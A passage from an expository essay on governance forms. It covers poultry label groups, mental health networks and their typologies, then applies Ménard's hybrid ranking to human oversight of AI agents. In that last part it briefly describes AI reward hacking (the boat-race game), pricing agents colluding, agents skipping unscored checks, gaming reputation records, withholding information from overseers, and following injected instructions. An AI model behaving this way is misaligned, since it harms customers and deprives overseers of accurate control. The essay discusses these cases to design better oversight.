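The forms may also have cost about the same to run, as neighboring forms did in the invented cost lines. Governance is usually a small part of what a product costs. Suppose a label chicken sells for 40 francs, of which 2 francs pay for negotiating, planning and checking. A form that is 10 percent more expensive to run then adds 20 centimes, or half a percent of the price. A farm could lose more than that by wasting a little feed, and no group would lose its customers over a 20-centime difference.

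On this account, the ranking is correct but matters less. Partners who avoid the extremes could choose among the hybrid forms on other grounds, such as whether farmers want a vote. This conclusion would not hold where a single failure is very expensive. For example, a form that is slightly worse at catching contaminated feed may cost the same as the others in ordinary years but ruin the label in a year when it misses some.

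Finally, the groups may have faced too little competition for the differences between them to matter. After supermarkets took up label chicken in 1975, production grew by about 20 percent a year, enough to double in about four years. In a market growing that fast, a group with high costs can keep selling and even expand. The practices in the 1994 case could also have protected weaker producers. Raynaud and Valceschini describe the clauses that kept slaughterhouses from competing as a way of dividing the market among those under the same label. The clauses applied within labels, so they are not evidence that the three groups divided the market among themselves. But where certifiers fix prices and turn away new farmers, steady market shares are weak evidence of who is more efficient.

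Twenty years of survival is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, both against the ranking and for the view that the three forms were equally good. Researchers would need to compare costs or results directly. *Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances* uses research alliances for this purpose because outsiders can learn more about them than about dealings inside a company, and can measure their success by the new technology the partners produce. For the poultry groups, a comparable measure would be the governance cost per kilogram of chicken in years when demand had stopped growing and nobody set a minimum price.

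## Does a stronger center work better? Four mental health networks

Survival is even weaker evidence of a good form for a mental health network than it was for the French poultry groups. Shoppers who find a label chicken too expensive can buy another one, but people with a severe mental illness who depend on public services usually cannot switch to another city's clinics, and the state may go on paying for a network of agencies that works badly. To find out whether a stronger center helps, researchers therefore have to measure how the clients are doing.

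### What the four-city comparison found

In the early 1990s, Keith Provan and Brinton Milward, two specialists in public management at the University of Arizona, compared the mental health systems of Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson (*A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness*, 1995). In systems like these, one client may get medication from a clinic, a room from a housing charity and job training from a third agency. If the clinic changes the medication and nobody tells the housing staff, they may mistake a side effect for a relapse. So a client can get poor care overall even if each agency does its own job well.

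The study judged each city by outcomes for samples of clients, as reported by the clients, their families and their case managers. Case managers arrange a client's services and have some interest in reporting success, so the other two groups provided a check on them. The rest of the data came from surveys, interviews, documents and observation. In *Interorganizational cooperation in community mental health*, Provan, Sebastian and Milward used data from the same four cities, which had 138 agencies in total, to study how agencies referred clients to one another and coordinated their cases.

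Network researchers describe such links with two measures that are easy to confuse. Density is the share of possible links that exist, and centralization is how far the links run through one member. Twelve agencies can form 66 pairs. If one agency is the core and the other 11 deal only with it, there are 11 links, density is 17 percent, and centralization is at its maximum. If the agencies form a ring in which each deals with two neighbors, there are 12 links and almost the same density, but no center. If every agency deals with every other, density is 100 percent and there is still no center.

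Providence had the best client outcomes. Its services were highly centralized around one core mental health agency, and dense links among the other agencies mattered less. Provan and Milward attributed the differences between the cities to four factors: how the network integrated its services, how an outside authority controlled it, how stable the system was, and how much money it had.

They thought that outside control worked best when it was direct and undivided. A state that pays the core agency directly can set requirements and check the results, whereas an agency with several funders may have to satisfy several sets of rules. Stability gives staff time to learn whom to call, much as the rail-freight managers needed years to learn how the other company worked. Stability was a major factor even in networks that were short of money. More money raised what a network could achieve but did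 not ensure that the network would achieve it.

### How far four cities can take the argument

The four factors are hard to separate with only four cities. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and four cities can show at most four of them. Isolating the effect of centralization would require two cities that differed in it but were alike in control, stability and money. Providence had the advantage in more than one respect, so results attributed to its center may have come from its budget.

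Good results may also have made a network stable and well funded, by attracting money and helping it keep its staff. Or clients in one city may have been less ill to begin with. Provan and Milward treated their explanation as propositions for others to test, which is the right way to read it.

The ranking of the cities also depends on whose outcomes count. In *Do Networks Really Work?* (2001), Provan and Milward argued that a network can be effective at one level and not at another. If agencies cooperate so well that clients spend fewer nights in hospital, the clients and the state gain, but a hospital in the network loses income and may want to leave. The 1995 study gave priority to client outcomes, which is reasonable for a health service but does not show whether the arrangement suited each agency.

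### Three forms of network governance

Provan later developed a more general account with Patrick Kenis of Tilburg University. In *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), they define a network as three or more legally independent organizations that work toward a collective goal as well as their own. They distinguish its governance from operational links such as referrals, and ask who makes decisions about the network as a whole.

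Under shared governance, the members decide together, at regular meetings or informally. They have roughly equal power over network decisions even if some are much larger than others. Under a lead organization, one member coordinates all the main decisions. A hospital may do this in community health and a police department in community policing. The core agency in Providence provided services itself, so the 1995 result supports using a lead organization more directly than it supports using a separate body.

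The third form is a network administrative organization, an entity that exists only to govern the network. It may be a single facilitator, or an office with a director, staff and a board that includes network members. Typically the board decides strategy and the director handles daily business. Provan and Kenis mention two wood-processing networks made up entirely of commercial firms but governed by nonprofit administrative bodies.

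They argue that no form is best everywhere, and that four conditions predict which will work:

| Condition | Shared governance | Lead organization | Administrative organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust among members | Widespread | Little, and centered on one member | Moderately widespread |
| Number of members | Few | Moderate | Moderate to many |
| Agreement on goals | High | Moderately low | Moderately high |
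| Need for network-level skills | Low | Moderate | High |

The important feature of trust is how widely members share it. In a self-governing network, most members must trust most of the others, though not necessarily deeply. A network run by a lead organization needs much less shared trust, because each member deals mainly with the leader. A network run by an administrative body needs an intermediate amount, because its members must supervise the director together and cannot do that if they distrust one another.

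The number of members matters because a small group can settle problems face to face. Provan and Kenis suggest that shared governance is most likely to work with fewer than six to eight members, but they add that no exact number is correct and that widespread trust allows for more. Beyond a certain size, members either neglect the network's business or spend much of their time on it.

Agreement on goals is different from trust. A housing charity may trust a hospital to keep its promises and still think the network should spend its money on housing rather than hospital beds. Members who agree on goals can govern themselves. If they agree on little, a lead organization can decide for them in the short run, although Provan and Kenis doubt that this lasts. An administrative body needs a core of committed members to run its board.

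Network-level skills include applying for grants, monitoring quality, settling conflicts and dealing with funders. Networks need these skills more when members' tasks depend on each other or when outsiders make demands on the network as a whole. A group of clinics may have nobody who can write a joint funding application, and a lead organization may be reluctant to pay for skills it does not need itself. NIHR's *Key lessons for network management in health care*, which offers guidance for the British health service, similarly describes networks with a central authority as most successful at a pre-defined task with a complex division of labor, and flat networks as often most successful at sharing information and ideas.

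The conditions put the three forms in different orders. As the number of members and the need for skills increase, the order is shared governance, lead organization, administrative body, but by trust and agreement on goals, the administrative body comes between the other two. A group that gradually loses trust would therefore not move step by step toward a separate administrative body, and might do better to skip that form and accept a lead organization. This is a problem for any ranking in which more difficulty always leads to the same next step.

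Provan and Kenis also do not say which form to choose when the conditions favor different ones. They propose that a form is less likely to work the more conditions it fails to match and the worse the mismatch is, but they do not weight the conditions. In a network with high trust and forty members, the trust is a reason for shared governance and the size is a reason against it, and they do not say how much trust would make up for the size.

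### What each form makes difficult

Choosing a suitable form does not end the difficulties. Provan and Kenis describe three tensions that managers face in every network, and propose which side each form tends to favor:

| Tension | Shared governance | Lead organization | Administrative organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency or inclusion | Inclusion | Efficiency | More balanced, but toward efficiency |
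| Internal or external legitimacy | Internal | External | Both, one after the other |
| Flexibility or stability | Flexibility | Stability | Stability |

The first row concerns time. Members of a self-governing network often begin with enthusiasm and then tire of meetings. A few end up doing most of the work and become frustrated, and the network drifts toward centralization. A lead organization saves the others this effort, but they may lose interest in a network that seems to serve the leader.

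Legitimacy here means that people accept the network as a proper way of doing things. Members need to believe that working with competitors is worthwhile, while funders and governments need to see one credible organization. These needs can conflict. If the director of an administrative body always meets the state's officials, the agencies may feel they have lost their own standing with their funders. In the wood-processing networks, the administrative bodies did not attend to the need they had neglected until after a crisis.

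Flexibility lets members join, leave and change the rules quickly, and stability lets them learn each other's strengths. The four-city study found that stability helped clients, but a stable network that cannot adapt will do worse as laws and funding change.

Because of these tensions, members may withdraw their effort from a center they no longer regard as theirs, a cost that the earlier cost lines did not show separately. Provan and Kenis acknowledged in 2008 that no empirical research had examined how the tensions affect network governance.

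They also expect change to run mostly in one direction. A self-governing network that succeeds attracts more members and needs more skills, so it may turn to a leader or an administrative body. The reverse is unlikely, because leaders hold on to their role and a large network rarely becomes small again. An administrative body is the least likely form to change, so a funder that imposes one too early may find it hard to undo.

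### Fifteen years of tests

*Modes of network governance revisited* (Van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) found 1,357 journal articles that cited the typology between 2008 and 2022, and kept the 184 empirical studies that treated a whole network as their subject. Of those that covered a single sector, about 40 percent concerned health and social work, so the most evidence comes from the field where the argument began.

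The studies show that the three forms are useful for describing real networks, but most cannot show whether a better match produces better results. About 85 percent were case studies, and only 34 used quantitative analysis. Another 18 used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that successful cases share. About three quarters observed their networks at only one point in time, which makes it hard to test a proposition about how networks change.

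To test the theory properly, researchers need to study both networks whose form suits their conditions and networks whose form doesn't. Suppose they study 100 networks and find that 35 of the 50 well-matched ones meet their goals, compared with 20 of the 50 badly matched ones. That would be good evidence for the theory. A case study of one successful, well-matched network is also compatible with the theory, but it would look the same if 35 of the badly matched networks had succeeded too. Published cases also probably overstate success, because a network that collapsed in its first year is no longer there to study.

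Van den Oord and colleagues conclude that the best way to organize a network depends on its conditions. They also write that systematic evidence is still lacking on which form is effective under which conditions. Kenis co-wrote both the theory and the review, so he had no obvious reason to understate the support for the theory.

### Two typologies side by side

Both typologies start with partners who coordinate among themselves, move to a leading partner and end with a separate body, although Ménard stopped treating leadership as its own group in 2021. The similar labels make several differences look smaller than they are.

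| Point of comparison | Ménard | Provan and Kenis |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Two or more partners that pool decisions and some property | Three or more organizations with a collective goal |
| Joint ventures | Included, near the firm | Excluded |
| Standard for a good form | Lowest cost for the partners' needs | Results for the network as a whole |
| What predicts the form | Mutual dependence and uncertainty | Trust, numbers, goals, need for skills |
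| Role of trust | Present in every form | A condition that helps to decide the form |
| Power of the separate body | May include penalties | May be a single facilitator |

The predictors partly overlap. Task interdependence, which Provan and Kenis include under the need for skills, is close to the coordination needs that Gulati and Singh found in company alliances. Protecting a network from sudden changes in funding or regulation resembles Ménard's concern with uncertainty. But none of the four conditions measures how much a member would lose by leaving, and Ménard has no variable for disagreement about goals. The partners he describes want to earn more and argue over how to divide the earnings, whereas public agencies may disagree about what the network is for.

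The separate bodies also differ in strength, and some are no stronger than their members. The French millers gave their entity a court that could expel them. Provan and Kenis assume that members follow a network's rules voluntarily, and the administrative organization they describe may be one person who arranges meetings and writes applications. Such a facilitator would rank below many lead organizations in authority over the partners.

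### Twelve agencies, two recommendations

The two approaches can diverge, as a hypothetical network shows. Twelve agencies in one county serve people with severe mental illness. Their offices and counselors could serve other clients just as well, and an agency that left would lose only about 2 percent of its income. The state rarely changes its rules and announces changes a year ahead.

Dependence is low and changes are easy to foresee, so Ménard's approach supports a trust-based network at most. Provan and Kenis would instead recommend an administrative organization, based on their four conditions. Twelve members are probably too many to govern themselves. Trust is moderate, since a survey found that 35 of the 66 pairs of agencies (53 percent) trust each other. Nine of the twelve agencies agree that the main goal is to keep clients out of hospital. The state wants one joint application and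 one annual report on quality, and no agency has staff who can prepare them.

Much of the disagreement arises because the approaches count gains to different parties. For example, a coordinator might cost $70,000 a year, save each agency $2,000 worth of staff time, and prevent ten hospital stays that would each cost the state $12,000.

- If the agencies pay, each contributes about $5,830 to save $2,000. They will not hire the coordinator.
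- If the state pays, it spends $70,000 to save $120,000 and is $50,000 better off. The agencies gain as well.

If the partners chose the form that cost them least, they would stay with informal coordination, and clients would spend more nights in hospital. If the state counts as a partner, the coordinator is also the better choice on cost. So anyone who applies Ménard's ranking to a public service has to decide whether to include the funder and the clients in the calculation.

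The recommendations can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the twelve agencies jointly build a crisis center that only they can use, and the state begins to change its payment rules without warning. The agencies quarrel over the cost until only the 11 pairs that include the main mental health clinic still trust each other. Dependence and uncertainty are now both high, so Ménard's approach points to a governing body. But three of the four conditions (low trust, a moderate number of members and weak agreement on goals) favor the clinic as lead organization, and only the need for skills favors a separate body.

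The better recommendation depends on whether the agencies would let the body impose real penalties. If it can fine or expel a member that does not pay its share, the agencies need less trust in one another, as the millers' court showed. If it can only persuade them, a board of twelve suspicious directors will probably get little done, and the clinic would do better because every agency already works with it. But the clinic would then be dividing costs that it also has to pay, so the other eleven would be wise to ask for an outside check on its accounts before they agree.

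## Applying the ranking to the oversight of AI systems

Unlike the twelve agencies, an AI system has no staff, no budget and no option of leaving. Anyone who wants to use Ménard's ranking to design oversight first has to decide what takes the place of the partners, the decisions they pool and what they stand to lose.

An oversight arrangement divides decisions between an AI system and the people or bodies answerable for it. Arrangements range from the system acting on its own to a person making every decision. Those in between matter most for AI agents, which can take actions, such as running programs or placing orders, as well as write text.

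### Three relations

The simplest relation is between one person and one system. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm uses an AI agent to sort and pay invoices. The agent has no property of its own, so the partners are the firm and the company that supplies the agent. The firm contributes its files, bank account and reputation. The supplier contributes the agent, which makes some of the decisions about the firm's assets that the firm used to make alone.

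Several agents may also share a task. For example, one might plan a trip, another compare fares and a third book the tickets. If one company runs all three, the team is more like a department than a hybrid. If the agents act for different companies, those companies are the partners, and the agreement among them may be a hybrid in Ménard's full sense.

The third relation is among organizations. A company that develops AI systems may deal with outside evaluators who test its systems, with rival developers and with governments. These organizations are legally separate, but they may hand some decisions, such as whether a new system is safe enough to release, to a body they set up together. This relation fits Ménard's definition best. However, a government that can compel the developer is an outside authority, as the European Commission was for Galileo, rather than a partner.

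| | One person, one system | A team of agents | Bodies overseeing a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | The user and the system's supplier | The people or firms for whom the agents act | The developer, evaluators, rival developers |
| Pooled decisions | What the system may do with the user's files, money and name | Who does which task, and whose result counts | When to test, release or halt a system |
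| Dependence | What the user would lose by changing systems | How far one agent's work is useless without another's | What each would lose if the others withdrew |
| Uncertainty | Situations the instructions do not cover | Failures that upset the plan midway | Abilities or accidents nobody expected |
| Possible center | The user, or a separate control office | A coordinating agent, or a person above the team | A body that can inspect and penalize |

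The three levels of the ranking correspond to three ways of overseeing the bookkeeper's agent. In a trust-based arrangement, the agent pays invoices on a standing permission and she reads its records afterwards. In a leader-led one, she approves every significant payment herself. A governing body would be a separate control office whose rules bind both her and the agent, so she could not approve a payment above the limit.

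### What already connects the two fields

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) made the main connection between contract theory and AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They start with the reward function, a formula that scores what an AI system does and so determines what it learns to do. Designers cannot write one that covers every situation, for much the same reasons that the bed maker and the workshop could not write a complete contract. Nobody thinks of everything, thinking costs money, and some things that matter are too hard to measure. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to spin in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

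If gaps are unavoidable, someone has to decide what happens in them, and Ménard's forms differ in who decides. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that people sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose, because they plan to renegotiate when they know more or expect a third party to fill the gaps. Similarly, a firm may revise its AI agent's instructions every month, or let an outside board rule on cases the instructions do not cover.

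Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's best-known example also shows where the comparison is weakest. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, because law, custom and the fear of dismissal fill that gap in the contract. They conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward.

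Ménard found informal relationships of this kind in hybrids of every strength. People who oversee AI agents can rely less on such relationships and must write more down. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people must state in advance the reasons that human colleagues pick up through conversation, in a form that the agent can follow and its principal can later inspect. Current language models have learned many everyday expectations from human writing, such as not breaking a vase, so the gap between what people and AI agents understand without being told is probably narrower than it was in 2018. But a bookkeeper cannot assume that her agent knows the unwritten customs of her office.

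*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies transaction costs directly to AI agents. An agent with a task can do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, pass it to another agent that has earned its trust, or try an agent it doesn't know. The options differ in cost and chance of failure, and they range roughly from Coase's firm to his market. The researchers expect AI to be cheap to use for routine tasks because monitoring is easy, but for high-consequence tasks, checking may cost so much that a human is cheaper. They also point out that when a task's value is low enough, arranging and verifying its delegation costs more than the task is worth.

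Other recent work uses related ideas about organization and governance, but not the ranking. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) compares single agents to firms, teams to corporate hierarchies and larger ecosystems to platform markets, with no hybrid stage. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) uses historical political institutions as templates for agent teams, and reports that the choice of template strongly affects their performance. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies transaction cost economics to AI systems that write code, and claims to be the first to do so. *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence* uses the term "hybrid governance" for the mix of public and private bodies in the AI strategies that governments released between 2017 and 2019. No published work appears to apply Ménard's ranking to AI oversight, so the mapping in the table is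 untested.

The ranking is still worth trying because it replaces a vague question with several precise ones. A manager who asks how much autonomy an agent should have tends to give one answer for the whole system. Using the ranking, she would instead ask which decisions the agent shares, what each party would lose if the arrangement ended, and how often something will happen that the instructions do not cover. The ranking also comes with examples of failure, such as the canned-vegetable company that had too many farmers to monitor. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the formal vocabulary of delegation carries over cleanly to AI, but its underlying assumptions do not. Most objections to the mapping concern those assumptions.

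### A party that owns nothing and cannot leave

Unlike the partners in a hybrid, an AI system owns no property, bears no losses and cannot leave. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems are not agents under the common law, a status that would give their principals a familiar set of rights and duties. When an AI system causes a loss, nobody can sue it, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that its owner may escape liability too, by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what it did.

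The table above meets most of this objection by treating the people and companies behind the system as the partners. The bookkeeper's firm and the supplier own assets, can lose money and can end their contract. Penalties also have to fall on them, since a fine has no effect on software. A firm that wants payments made carefully can hold back part of the supplier's fee until the yearly accounts are clean.

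Another answer is to give AI systems property. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose companies called A-corps that would hold separate assets for AI agents to use. They expect people to want A-corps for their own protection, because nobody will give a partly trusted agent unlimited access to a bank account. An A-corp could not avoid liability by claiming that an agent had exceeded its powers, because the law would recognize only the A-corp. The three also favor limited liability for an A-corp's owners, as in ordinary corporations, so the threat of a penalty would be limited by the A-corp's assets. If an A-corp with $50,000 caused $500,000 of damage, the victims would bear $450,000 unless the A-corp was insured.

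Copying is a harder problem, particularly for arrangements that rely on trust. The diamond dealer paid his debts because he had only one reputation, and defaulting would have ruined it everywhere at once. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) argues that human institutions assume participants like him, but an engineer can copy an agent's skill without copying its account or its history.

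They illustrated this with a small simulation. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software served eight customers, who posted 64 route-planning tasks. The software did the same work at the same times in three runs, but the rules gave the copies a different standing in each:

- Each copy was a new supplier with its own duties and its own pay. The market then had 40 participants.
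- The copies were only extra capacity under license from the original owner, who collected the pay. There were 24 participants, plus 64 short-lived workers without accounts.
- Each copy was a successor that shared its original's obligations, so that one member of the family could discharge a duty for all. There were 40 participants again.

If a club expels a dishonest agent under the first rule, the agent's copies keep trading. Under the third rule, the club might hold the whole family responsible. Gurney and Morstatter did not test this, because every task in their simulation succeeded. But the example implies that a reputation can discipline an agent only where the rules specify which copies share it.

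Tomašev and colleagues propose a use of reputation that does not depend on the system caring about it. Agents with a short or poor record would face mandatory checks and caps on the value of their transactions, while agents with a good record would work with little intervention. Whoever sets the permissions would rely on the record, much as a lender relies on a credit history. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that an agent could build a spotless record by accepting only easy tasks.

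These replies leave one part of the objection unanswered. By Ménard's test of whether a member can leave, only the bookkeeper's firm and its supplier can be a hybrid, not the bookkeeper and her agent.

### Orders, the off switch and the rubber stamp

A related objection is that people can give an AI system orders or turn it off. Partners in a hybrid have no such power over one another, so the bookkeeper's dealings with the agent look like delegation inside a hierarchy, however much freedom she gives it.

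This is correct for formal authority, the right to decide, but not necessarily for real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how one person can hold the first while another holds the second. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too different, she will approve it because she might pick something worse.

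In their model, the superior learns which of several projects is best with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If she knows, she picks the project she prefers, which is worth B to her. If only he knows, he proposes the one he prefers and she accepts it. His choice is worth a fraction α of B to her on average, where α measures how well their aims agree. Her expected gain, before the cost of informing herself, is

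E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

As an invented example, let B be 100, e be 0.9 and α be 0.8. If the bookkeeper has a one-in-two chance of understanding a case well enough to judge it, she gains 50 + 36 = 86. If she has so many cases that the chance falls to one in ten, she gains 10 + 64.8 = 74.8. The agent's proposal now settles 81 percent of cases instead of 45 percent, although her right to overrule it has not changed. When α is only 0.2, the same loss of attention cuts her gain from 59 to 26.2. Inattention therefore harms her much more when the agent's aims differ from hers, and she may be able to find out whether they differ only by examining cases closely.

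Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority. Both are common when a system sends proposals faster than a person can review them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and override the recommendation in practice. Otherwise approval is a formality, and the person may be blamed for something she could not control. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system can acquire real authority by choosing which options people see and how it describes the trade-offs, even if managers keep final approval.

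So the ranking has to follow real authority to be useful for describing a person and an AI system. An arrangement in which a clerk approves 400 payments a day belongs near the trust-based end, although it formally has a leader. The distinction between formal and real authority works differently in the third relation, because an evaluator usually cannot order a developer to do anything and the parties have to negotiate formal authority.

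Aghion and Tirole also show that formal authority can be divided. A contract, a charter or the law may give a subordinate some decisions and leave the rest to the superior, as when shareholders vote on a merger but not on daily business. Their subordinate needs no right to quit, because in the basic model the superior's choice always leaves him at least as well off as if he did nothing. This makes their theory easier to apply to an AI agent than Ménard's, which relies on the possibility of leaving.

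One reason for delegating authority to people may not apply to AI agents. A human subordinate gathers less information if he expects his boss to overrule him, so a boss may give up the right to interfere in order to keep him motivated. An AI agent probably does not lose motivation in this way, so its user has less reason to give up that right. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield nevertheless think that this model of delegation may matter for future systems that act strategically, because a system with its own aims would have a reason to withhold information that people could use to intervene. They call this idea speculative.

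### Harm to people outside the arrangement

Discrete alignment compares the costs that the parties to a transaction bear, and these can be low because somebody else bears some of the cost. The state's hospital bills raised the same problem for the mental health agencies. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) observes that agency law has always covered the third parties an agent deals with, as well as the principal and the agent.

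Agents that trade with one another are an example. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports experiments in which language models ran companies in a simulated market with two sellers. Earlier work had found that such agents learn to divide the market and keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Both sellers gain from this, so neither has a reason to ask for a stronger center, and the buyers have no say. Across 90 runs per condition, institutional rules reduced collusion substantially compared with both no governance and a written constitution for the agents. The markets were simulated, but sellers in real markets would have much the same incentives.

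As with the agencies, the cost comparison can include the outsiders' losses. It then helps someone designing oversight, but it no longer predicts what the parties will choose unless a law, an insurer or a customer makes them pay for those losses.

Adding up losses also does not settle who is accountable for them. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that an organization may have to defend an AI system's output as its own action. When one company supplies the model, another combines it with other software and a third acts on the result, comparing transaction costs does not show which of them should defend the output.

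### A center that knows less than the agent

A leading firm often gained that position because it knew more than its partners, as the homebuilder did about the order of work on a site. But a person supervising an AI agent may know less than the agent does about the code it writes or the contracts it has read. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* notes that the classic theory of supervisory control dealt with physical machines, where people could establish what had happened. Establishing whether a legal summary is right is often harder.

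A center does not always need to know how to do the work, though. The bed maker can measure a hinge without knowing how to press one. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that people delegate a task only if they can verify its outcome precisely, and otherwise split it into smaller tasks until they can. This suits software that has to pass tests better than open-ended research, which they accept takes a lot of effort to check. Enforcing a limit takes even less knowledge than checking the work. The control office in the bookkeeper's firm does not have to understand an invoice to enforce a cap of $10,000.

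Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a center might also learn something from an agent's requests for help. An agent whose aims match a person's loses little when she overrules it, but an agent with different aims loses a lot. Willingness to ask could therefore be a sign of matching aims. Counting requests would not be enough, because an agent could ask about harmless matters and act alone on those where it would lose by being overruled.

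Tomašev and colleagues note that a central agent coordinating many others has a complete view of the work but may become a bottleneck, and that the whole team stops if it fails.

Some doubt whether designers should start from human organizations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls management structures built for human workers a reasonable starting point for agents, but says they reflect human limits that agents may not share. Gurney and Morstatter go further and call the whole record of human institutions a sample of size one. They would describe each institution by a list of features, such as who holds which positions, rights and duties, and search for combinations that no human society has tried. They grant that the search may keep producing familiar forms. Until someone does that search, the ranking is easier to use because every step on it has a documented case.

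### Four deployments

The table applies only Ménard's two predictors, mutual dependence and consequential uncertainty, to four invented deployments. These examples show what the ranking gets right and what it misses.

| Deployment | Dependence | Consequential uncertainty | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Low | Low | Near the market |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | High | High | Leader-led network or governing body |
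| Agent that buys from other firms' agents | Low at first | Moderate | Market, or trust-based network |
| Payment agent with rare errors that nobody can undo | Low | Low | Near the market |

A fundraiser at a charity uses an AI assistant to draft letters, which she edits and sends herself. She could switch to another assistant in an afternoon. Tomašev and colleagues give drafting an email as an example of a reversible task, and her letters are similar because she can delete a bad draft. A loose arrangement is right for this work, and a control office for letters would cost more than it saved.

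The placement changes if the assistant begins to send the letters, because she cannot take back a message that a donor has read. The placement also depends on what she asks for. The assistant's selection matters little when it proposes three ways to thank a donor, but when it reduces 200 grant applications to a shortlist of three, it rejects 197 that she never reads.

An online shop uses the **coding agent** to repair faults in the software its customers are using. The shop's engineers have spent three months writing instructions and tests that would be worth little with any other supplier, and serious faults are almost by definition unforeseen. Under the ranking, high dependence and high uncertainty are both reasons for a strong central authority, which is sensible in this case.

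The answer is still too coarse because the agent makes very different kinds of decisions. Like the French millers, the shop can vary its procedure with the type of decision. The agent may freely change a separate copy of the software. An engineer approves each change to the live version. Nobody on the repair team, human or AI, can delete customer records without a second department's approval.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend that in high-stakes work an agent should receive access only for its current task and only until that task ends, and that it should give a sub-agent no more access than the sub-agent needs. They are partly concerned that an outsider may hide instructions in a customer's message and that an agent with valid credentials may follow them. Limiting what the agent can do protects the business even when the agent's judgment fails.

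The **buying agent** orders bed linen for a hotel from the agents of several manufacturers. Plain sheets are a standard product, so the hotel can buy them on the market. Tomašev and colleagues favor decentralized market hubs, where agents bid for work under self-enforcing contracts. If a seller's agent wins an order at $900 but the seller fails to deliver, and the hotel pays $1,000 elsewhere, the seller could owe the hotel the $100 difference.

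This is the only one of the four deployments in which agents act for separately owned firms on both sides, so it could become a hybrid in the strict sense. If the hotel and one manufacturer designed a fabric together and let their agents manage a shared stock of it, neither firm could leave cheaply. They would need at least a trust-based arrangement, with a person on each side whom the other could call.

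The ranking does not cover two risks here. The sellers' agents may learn to keep prices high together, and no contract between the hotel and one seller deals with that. The hotel's agent may also order 5,000 sheets instead of 500. Agency law determines when an agent can bind its principal, but if AI systems are not agents under the common law, the parties cannot be sure that its rules apply. They would do better to agree in advance on the largest order an agent can place without a person's signature.

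The bookkeeper's **payment agent** looks like the easiest of the four by Ménard's criteria. The firm could replace it within a day, so dependence is low. The invoices are similar from month to month, and the agreement specifies exactly what the agent should do, which is pay the right supplier the right amount. It therefore falls near the market on both predictors, where the agent works on a standing permission and the bookkeeper reads a monthly report.

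About once in five years, the agent sends $500,000 to the wrong account and the money cannot be recovered, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Suppose a clerk who approves every large payment catches only 40 percent of such errors, because she is busy and the forged invoices look genuine, while a separate control office catches 90 percent.

| Arrangement | Running cost per year | Expected loss per year | Total |
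|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission, monthly report | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Clerk approves large payments | $30,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Separate control office | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |

The standing permission has the lowest running costs, but it is the most expensive arrangement once the lost money is counted. Which arrangement costs least depends on whether mistaken payments can be recovered. If the bank could recover 95 percent of every mistaken payment, the totals would be $15,000, $33,000 and $60,500, and the standing permission would be the cheapest. When errors can't be undone, the control office is the cheapest of the three once the expected loss exceeds $60,000 a year, which for a payment of this size means a 12 percent chance of error.

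The table still understates the danger, since a firm with reserves of $300,000 would not survive the first error. Experience is also a poor guide, because a firm with a one-in-five chance of an error each year has about a 51 percent chance of three years without one (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A rule that relaxes supervision after a clean record would do so just as the firm became confident, although the risk had not changed.

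Neither of Ménard's predictors covers this case. The $500,000 was never an investment in the agent, so asset specificity does not apply. Consequential uncertainty does not apply either, because the agreement is clear and the agent fails to follow it. Counting the firm's whole bank balance as something that depends on the agent would stretch dependence to mean any possible loss. It is more useful to ask about reversibility separately, as Tomašev and colleagues do. They want firmer limits on liability and authority for irreversible tasks such as executing a trade or deleting a database.

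Reversibility also explains why the bookkeeper's formal authority helps her so little here. She can switch the agent off at any time, but by the time she knows she should, the payment has gone out. Better instructions may not help either. If the firm scores the agent by how many invoices it clears in an hour, the agent has a reason to skip checks that nobody scores, just as teachers whose pay depends on test results may neglect what the tests leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise conclude from economic research on incentives that rewarding measurable work less strongly sometimes protects work that cannot be measured.

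The firm may not need the whole control office. Suppose it holds every payment to a new account for two days, which costs $15,000 a year in delays and recovers 80 percent of the money that would otherwise be lost. The total with the standing permission is 10,000 + 15,000 + 20,000 = $45,000, less than any arrangement in the table. The hold is a strong rule over a single decision, much like the diamond dealers' power of exclusion. It works only if the bookkeeper cannot lift it. Forgers usually claim that an invoice is urgent, so the power to make exceptions should belong to someone who does not have to answer the supplier's calls.

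## Teams of AI agents with and without a coordinator

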